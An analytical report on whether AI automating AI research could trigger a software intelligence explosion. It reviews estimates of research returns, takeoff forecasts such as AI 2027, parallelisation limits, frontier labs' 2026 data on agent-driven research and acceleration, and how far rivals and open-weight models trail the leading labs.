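The table gives estimates for several fields. Most come from Epoch AI's work, as Eth and Davidson report it. The chess range and the language model figures, which are originally from Ho and Whitfill (2025), come from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026).

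| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | – |

Language models and image recognition are the fields closest to the systems that might automate AI research, and both central estimates are above one. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is higher, at about 1 to 4. They argue that studies of training efficiency leave out later improvements, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. Including these might double r, and new abilities that no efficiency measure captures might double it again. Both doublings are rough guesses, and the upper end of the range depends on them.

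They also point out that an r of this size would not be unusual for computing. Davidson earlier estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending on hardware produced roughly seven doublings of computing power per dollar over the long run, and roughly five for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because they include gains that came from mass production and manufacturing experience rather than research.

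All the estimates describe the past, when researchers also had more compute for experiments every year, which a lab with fixed chips would not. And r must fall eventually, because there is some limit to what a given stock of chips can do. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems able to automate AI research, though they call its height tremendously uncertain. On common estimates, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26. If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, it would need about a hundredth of that compute. This suggests that software could still improve a lot, but it doesn't show how quickly r would decline along the way.

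### How fast and how far

Even if r is known, the length of a takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes. In the first example above, the 15 months would become 15 years if the first doubling took a year.

The starting speed depends on how many AI researchers the lab can run. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a leading model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people doing frontier AI research at probably under 10,000. But the first AI able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies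 would do only the work of a few thousand experts, at least until the software improved. Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that full automation would shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two months.

They then calculate what would follow if the first doubling took one month. If r is 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Each doubling takes longer, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. That is not far from their very rough estimate of the pace at the time, about 64-fold a year, which includes gains from better and more plentiful hardware. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and the equation reaches infinity after about 81 days.

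Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated the size of the whole explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by adding a limit that software approaches as it improves. Their simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32 times and r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2 based on image recognition. They estimated a probability of about 60 per cent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that more than ten years would. Some of that 60 per cent does not require r to be above one, since a large enough initial speed-up can by itself fit several years of progress into the first year.

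In an example from 80,000 Hours, a lab with 10 million AI workers makes three years of progress in one. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has recently grown more than threefold a year, so the lab could run about 270 million workers a year later, and each would also be more capable.

The estimate of the distance to the limit is the weakest part of Davidson and Houlden's forecast. They asked various people how AI software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two called it "totally fair" to say that the simulation should use a much wider range for this distance, which would raise the probability of very dramatic explosions. The figure of 20 per cent may therefore be too low, although a lower r or a slower start would reduce it.

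### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's model

80,000 Hours uses *AI 2027* as its example of a fast takeoff led by software. The scenario follows one leading American lab. In the accompanying *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) set out the calculations behind the scenario's final year. They measure AI's effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster the lab's software improves than it would with human researchers alone.

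| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| AI codes as well as the best engineers, but faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| AI matches the best human AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 |
| AI is far better than the best human AI researchers | November 2027 | 250 |
| AI is far better than the best people at every intellectual task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

For each step, the forecasters guess how long people would need to complete it by improving software alone. They then divide that time by the multiplier, which rises during the step. For example, they guess that people would need about 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. With a multiplier that climbs from 25 to 250, the step takes roughly three months.

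The calculation includes the lab's software and its human and AI researchers, but leaves out growth in its chips. That omission is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts nine months, since few new chip factories could open in that time. The surrounding story includes a Chinese rival, a stolen model and an anxious US government, but none of them affects the calculation. The guesses about how long human research would take are harder to defend, because no one has seen people take AI from the level of the best researcher to far beyond it. An error in such a guess changes the result by the same factor. If people would need 190 years instead of 19, the estimate rises from three months to two and a half years.

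The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since built a fuller model, the *AI Futures Model* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In this model, AI first takes over coding and then improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from their results. A lab that cannot run more experiments can still speed up if its AI picks better ones, so this loop can accelerate without an ever larger workforce.

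The model still covers only the lab. The lab's compute and human staff change over time, but they follow projections that the modellers supply as inputs. AI progress in the model does not speed up chip design, chip production or the rest of the economy. This omission matters little if the takeoff is over in months. If it lasts for years, the model could underestimate the speed of progress, because faster AI progress would have time to increase the lab's supply of chips.

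If a lab postpones the main training run of its next model by six weeks but continues its smaller-scale research, it can keep improving its software during the delay, and the takeoff may slip by much less than six weeks. If every improvement had to be built into the next large model before it could help with research, the takeoff would slip by much closer to the full six weeks.

### The time once round the loop

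How much of the loop has to wait for new models also matters for how fast it can go. Ord calls the time for one complete round the generation time. The fixed-compute equation leaves it out. (Ord's r is the exponent in that equation, so the lab with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 has an r of 1.1 in his paper and 1.2 here.)

The effect is largest in the most explosive cases. With a first doubling of one month and an r of 3, the equation gives infinitely many doublings in 81 days. If each round takes at least a month, the lab completes only two rounds in that time, and it could match the equation only if each round brought an enormous gain.

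Ord proves that software can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds of improvement take a finite total time and their gains add up without limit. Suppose the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter, and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so software can't reach infinity by any date, however large the gain from each round. If the first round still lasts a year but each later round takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years, and even a fixed gain per round is enough to reach infinity.

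Growth can still be extremely fast when every round takes the same amount of time. If the improvement in each round is proportional to the square of the present level, the number of digits in that level roughly doubles every round. This kind of growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity, and the research equation cannot produce it. Ord thinks it is the normal result of a strong loop once the model includes waiting times.

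In Ord's examples, one pass through a real loop can take decades (a new way of manufacturing chips), months (better pretraining) or seconds (improving the program that organises a model's work). The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too.

Burtsev finds a similar cap in a model built around the reproduction number. More research speeds up a self-amplifying loop only up to a point, after which the length of the development cycle limits it. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% per cycle, or a factor of 2.25 per year, no matter how much research the lab does.

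Monthly growth that rises from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30 could reach infinity in a finite time, or it could keep accelerating for ever without doing so. Measurements over a limited period cannot prove which kind of growth is under way, according to Ord. Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training.

His argument rules out infinitely fast progress, which nobody expected, but it is fully compatible with a dangerous takeoff. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, a lab would make a decade of ordinary progress every year.

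### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The fixed-compute equation treats a better AI as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence.

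Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks that depend on one another. AI can improve in two ways, each of which depends on the other. It can become more efficient, getting more done per unit of compute on tasks it can already do. It can also become more capable, which in his model means that the automation share f of research rises.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, research can still proceed at no more than

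(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

times the rate that the human staff could manage alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, this ceiling is about 6 times the human rate when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 per cent. If only the automation share rises, the lab has to spread the same AI workforce over more and more tasks. The ceiling goes up, but the lab doesn't have enough AI labour to reach it.

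A software-only explosion therefore has to meet two conditions. Let a 1 per cent advance in AI technology raise efficiency by η per cent and shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The conditions are

λη/β > 1  and  λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1

Acceleration requires two conditions, each with the same form as r > 1. Every doubling of research must more than double efficiency, and it must also more than double the ceiling set by human work. In the long run, whichever of the two gains fewer doublings per doubling of research determines the acceleration.

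Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a single figure of about 2.5-fold a year, then divides its logarithm by the logarithm of growth in lab staff, which is about 2.4-fold a year. This gives an estimated return of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is near the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, partly because leading labs have hired so quickly. Faster growth in staff for the same progress lowers the estimated return.

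Tadepalli measures capability using a metric from the evaluation organisation METR, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Length is the time a skilled person would need for the task. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. From the spread of lengths among METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling would automate about 60 per cent of the research work still left to people. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

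Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. In another 37 per cent capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7 per cent efficiency did but capability did not. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on input ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two, as it was in 80 per cent of the draws.

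The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The published estimates used for this rate range from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of compute, and excludes the much larger gains that grew with the size of training runs. If that estimate is the right one for a lab with a fixed number of chips, an explosion is very unlikely in this model.

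Tadepalli's model also omits some factors, including the compute a lab needs for experiments. It treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as a more efficient worker on that task, and it assumes that people always keep some share of the research. His result therefore applies to the period when AI is taking over research, and it cannot be compared directly with *AI 2027*, where AI eventually does all the research, and does it far better than people.

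### Limits to working in parallel

All of these calculations keep λ constant, however large the workforce becomes. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times faster, and a billion times as many would make it 250,000 times faster. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that such extrapolations are implausible. He asks readers to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they have to find, install and test possible improvements, and some of these steps cannot begin until others have finished.

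He therefore adds a second quantity to the model, the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time. Better tools raise this number. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, he mentions Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project.

If this number grows at least as fast as the AI workforce, the usual condition on r still holds. If it grows more slowly but still outpaces the rising difficulty of research, an explosion happens later. If it only keeps pace with that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, after which progress is exponential.

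Suppose the total workforce grows in proportion to the software level, A, but the useful workforce grows only in proportion to A^p, with p below one. The condition for an explosion then changes from r > 1 to r > 1/p. For the lab with an r of 1.2, p must be above 0.83, so each doubling of software has to raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once by at least 78 per cent. Historical estimates of r cannot show whether that will happen, because human research teams have never grown nearly as fast as an automated workforce would. An r above one is therefore not enough to predict an explosion driven by the size of the workforce, though an r below one would still rule it out.

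AI research isn't perfectly parallel, for two reasons. Some calculations in training have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they found.

A lab can start a new copy of an AI researcher with everything its colleagues know, whereas a new employee may need months to catch up. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-off increase in the number of researchers who can work together. He adds that AI researchers could become cleverer as well as more numerous, and that they won't leave to found a competitor. But copies of one model share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

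Very little research has measured how these effects balance out. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The experimenters would record the team size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or slow one another down, and then test how far that size rises with better coordination tools.

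## What the frontier labs' own records of 2026 show

AI labs already use large teams of AI agents in their own research. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much work these agents do, how often they succeed and how much they cost. We can use these figures to test whether, as the single-firm model predicts, AI takes over a growing share of a lab's research and thereby speeds up the lab's progress. The figures can't show directly whether software alone could sustain the acceleration, because the labs' supply of chips was also growing.

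### How much of the research AI does

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of agents. Until June, the company's agents together ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

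Spending and running time are inputs that a lab can waste, so OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

These rates cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over. Very little of what the agents wrote up to August was high-level planning. People also intervened at least once in over half of the longer tasks, those of four to eight hours, that agents completed successfully in the six months before OpenAI published its figures.

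Anthropic has a measure closer to the automation share f. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March, and 26 per cent in August. If 26 per cent were the true automation share, Tadepalli's formula would cap the lab's progress at about 2.2 times the human rate, even with unlimited AI labour. The real ceiling is probably higher, because AI also helps people with much of the other 74 per cent.

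### From busier researchers to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's products and tools as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

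Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate depends heavily on the elasticity of research output to code. If it is one third, for example, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output.

A lab whose staff each get four times as much done still doesn't progress four times as fast, because its experiments need chips and its training runs take months. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. *If Mythos* is very sceptical of this, and suggests that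 people working 40 times as fast would much more than double the pace. The two estimates are so far apart that the survey answer is of little use for predicting progress until someone measures how much staff productivity affects the overall pace.

Some of the friction is already visible at Anthropic, where staff now produce code faster than people can review it and more ideas than the company can pursue. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up some code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These gains are large, but the task is narrow. If a training process has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 52 times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham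 and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress is fast until the step that AI hasn't improved uses most of the compute.

Computing power looks scarce too. In August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if a shortage of chips limits their work more than a shortage of ideas. By August OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than ever, but they had far more computing power than in 2025, so the increase can't all be due to agents.

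### Whether AI can choose what to study

In the AI Futures Project's model, a lab overcomes a shortage of chips through better research taste. Outside studies differ on how much taste AI has. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI-generated research ideas scored highly against human ones, and a 2026 study that found AI weak both at choosing what to do and at doing it. Some of the weakness is in ordinary troubleshooting. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

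Anthropic's agents worked on the safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. After 800 hours of combined work, they had closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best achievable. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

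Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. In a second set of moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

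Anthropic responds to this weakness by arguing that AI rarely advances by sudden insight. Big ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a lab could speed up its research for some time with AI that never has a big idea. But a loop that runs only on small improvements should use them up sooner, which would appear as a rise in β in the research equation.

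### Whether progress has sped up

The most direct evidence for the single-firm model would be a lab whose models improve faster because AI does more of the work. Staff from METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic looking for such evidence and published the results in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

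This is the best support so far for the single-firm model. But outsiders can check little of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times. METR also thinks something other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

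A single strong model can change the estimated trend, which is part of the difficulty. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's estimates from the spring. If the trend is assumed to change with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it is assumed to change one model later, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, mostly because of Mythos Preview. That model seems to have been larger than its predecessors, so the jump might not repeat. On LessWrong, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted METR's later data with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

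AI progress has also sped up before without AI systems doing the research. The best ECI score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That was ten months before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, and roughly when labs turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One good idea about training can therefore roughly double the rate of progress. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures showed this speed-up. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs had not focused on in training.

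The writer Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in his September 2026 essay *Where's the intelligence explosion?* He had already questioned the jump at Mythos Preview by using Claude to convert Anthropic's internal scores to the public ECI scale, where the jump looked less impressive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that at least one converted score, for an older Claude model, doesn't match the public figure, though most of the others do. METR's lower figure for all developers gives Naam some support, but METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than their rivals.

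A simpler answer to the question in Naam's title is that an explosion may not look like one early on. For the lab with an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the last, so noisy benchmarks could hide the acceleration for several doublings. The lack of a visible explosion in 2026 is good evidence against a very strong loop already at work, but weak evidence about a loop that is still gaining strength as AI takes over more tasks.

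### The break in pretraining loss

Benchmarks become less useful as models master them, but labs can also track pretraining loss, which never reaches a perfect score. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

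From 2022 until early 2026, the pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

Ordinary growth in compute can't explain this. Under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the last, so steady growth in compute should have slowed improvement. The compute used in large training runs has historically grown about fourfold a year. If that growth had caused all of the earlier improvement, compute would have had to grow nearly 140-fold in six months to produce the new rate, even without diminishing returns.

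It is more plausible that stored-up compute and research suddenly took effect. In another LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that arrived around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

By a rough calculation, such a backlog could be large enough. The old rate would have lowered the loss by 0.077 over three and a half years. If two of those years contributed nothing, normal progress was about 0.05 a year, and six months at the new rate equals only a year and a half of normal progress. Two years of delayed work would more than account for that, without any help from AI researchers. But the backlog would run out after about a year. If the loss is still falling at the new rate in the second half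 of 2027, this explanation will look unlikely.

Loss also leaves out much of what matters for a feedback loop. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss broke its trend and the ECI did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone settles this, loss falling seven times faster is not evidence that AI's ability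 to do research is improving seven times faster.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a lab that has doubled its pace may not have a self-sustaining loop, because growth in its staff and chips contributes to that pace. Cunningham and colleagues try to isolate the loop by asking how much a one-point gain in a model's ECI score must add to research effort for progress to accelerate with all outside inputs held fixed.

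They take software efficiency and research effort to have each tripled every year, so the returns to research are

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Across past models, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). The calculation assumes that better software has the same effect as more compute, so gaining one point requires software efficiency to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. With r equal to one, this takes 15 per cent more research effort. If the extra point raises the lab's research effort by more than that, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

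To estimate what a point is really worth, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the time of the earlier model did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. They take Anthropic's fourfold survey figure as the later uplift, although they consider it very likely to be too high. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

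ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 per cent a point. Multiplied by 6.5, it gives a loop strength of about 0.56, where self-sustaining acceleration needs more than one. To reach the threshold, the uplift over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 suggests. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
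|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| The last 8 points brought all of the uplift | 15% | 17% |
| Research effort doubled instead of quadrupling | 15% | 4% |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. This estimate covers every stage of building a model, whereas the threefold figure covers only pretraining. On the tenfold estimate, the loop would already be self-sustaining. Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect, because the same progress then implies lower returns. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. A modeller would have to update both growth rates for the same period,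 since software progress may have sped up as well.

The last two rows concern the uplift. Averaging the gain per point over 16 points obscures any recent rise, and a rise is likely because early chatbots did little for research while current agents can run whole experiments. The next model's uplift depends on the gain from the next point. But the survey asked people about their own output, and people are only one input to research. If Redwood's guess is about right, a fourfold gain for individuals less than doubles the overall pace of progress. The survey also concerned Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so 16 points may not be the right distance.

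METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is compatible with a loop below the threshold. A loop with a strength of 0.56 still amplifies the lab's gains from new chips, data and staff, and progress also speeds up while the loop is getting stronger. But if those outside inputs stopped growing and the loop got no stronger, the acceleration would fade. A single-firm model with a fixed stock of chips would therefore misdescribe such a lab, even though AI was already doing much of its research.

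Labs could narrow the range by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for a randomised trial to measure how much productivity rises when models become more capable. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Opus 4.7, so a lab could randomly assign half its research teams to each model, keep their chips the same, and test whether the teams using Opus 4.8 get 15 per cent more done.

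## Whether one lab can keep its gains to itself

A strong feedback loop gives a lab a growing lead only if its rivals can't get the improvements. Benjamin Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* presents a small model in which a lab's lead depends on what it makes for itself and what it buys.

### Software made at home, hardware bought outside

Hoffman disputes the familiar argument that an AI able to improve itself gains a compounding advantage over its rivals. He says this follows only if self-improvement is the fastest route to a better AI. If an AI could improve sooner by earning money and buying what other firms make, it would do so, and its progress would depend on progress in the wider economy.

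In the model, an AI project needs software, S, which it develops itself, and hardware, H, which it buys. It spends a share a of its effort on its own algorithms and the rest on earning money for hardware. The effort available to it is the intelligence of its AI, I, so that

dS/dt = b × I × a

dH/dt = c × I × (1 − a)

Here b is how much software a unit of effort produces, and c is how much hardware it pays for. In Hoffman's first version, I is the logarithm of S × H, which gives both inputs steeply diminishing returns. In the general version, I can be any quantity that rises with S^u × H^v, where u and v measure how much each input matters. (Hoffman writes α and β for these exponents, but β already has a meaning in the research equation.)

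The project should put its next hour into its own algorithms, and not into paid work, whenever

u × b / S > v × c / H

The left side is the proportional gain from better software, and the right side is the gain from more hardware. A project that follows this rule brings the two into balance and from then on spends a share u/(u+v) of its effort on algorithms. If u and v are equal, that share is half, whatever hardware costs. When chips get cheaper, or when a richer economy pays more for the AI's work, the project ends up with more hardware but has no reason to divide its effort differently.

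If intelligence equals S^u × H^v, where S is software and H is hardware, growth is exponential when u and v add up to one and explosive when they add up to more. If both are 0.6, growth from better software alone would slow down, but a project that also buys hardware would grow explosively, because the sum is 1.2. Such a lab can't outgrow its dependence on the rest of the economy, because it accelerates only as long as other firms keep selling it chips without raising the price.

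Rivals can buy the same chips, so a lasting lead has to come mainly from software. Hoffman thinks the top project could at some point be far ahead of the next if the leading projects put most of their effort into algorithms and keep them secret. A single winner becomes unlikely if developers share their algorithms or license them for a fee, because anyone can then assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable.

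Investors can push a lab towards secrecy by paying for its hardware. Suppose the lab borrows W on top of its own effort I, measured in the same units. Once W/(W+I) exceeds v/(u+v), hardware's share of the total, the lab spends all its own effort on algorithms, and any further money buys more hardware than is ideal. (Hoffman's post prints software's share here, but his reasoning implies it should be hardware's. The two shares are equal when u = v.) This assumes that money can buy chips but not algorithms. In practice, a lab can hire a rival's staff, read its papers or pay to use its models.

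### Drexler's many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects recursive improvement without any single AI that improves itself. AI can take over more and more research tasks, including those in AI research, and developers then use the better tools to build the next ones. He expects this to lead eventually to what he calls comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each do some kind of work for people, including developing new services.

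Drexler's account fits one feature of the labs' records from 2026, in which many agents each complete a piece of research that a person has handed over. But a single company could run all the research services and keep their results secret, and it would then pull ahead just as Yudkowsky's single AI would. Drexler gives a reason to doubt that improvement will happen inside one mind, but only evidence about firms can test Hanson's claim that innovations spread between them.

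### How far rivals trail

The best-measured gap is between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and by this method it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Three earlier open models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

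Other general measures put the lag of open models at three to six months. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up when its score is not clearly lower, and the 2026 figure rises to six months if the score has to be higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months using METR's measure of task length. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

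How far open-weight models lag behind the leading models depends on the skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases that estimate for October 2026 on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Mythos Preview, five months earlier, so its lead was short even though it let only selected organisations use the model.

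A lab that hopes to pull away has to improve faster than its closest rivals, which also keep their models closed. Epoch AI's ECI scores show how quickly these labs overtake one another. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025. OpenAI passed that score 23 days later with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic passed it after 79 days with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex then scored 155.9 in February 2026, which Google exceeded after 14 days and Anthropic after 70. The margins of error span about ten points, far more than the differences between these models, so the exact day counts mean little. But none of the three labs showed any sign of pulling away from the other two.

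### The models that labs keep back

Public comparisons of labs' models begin when the models are released. A lab may have been using a model in its own research for months before then, and it may have better ones that it never releases. For recursive self-improvement, the relevant lead is the gap between the models that labs use internally.

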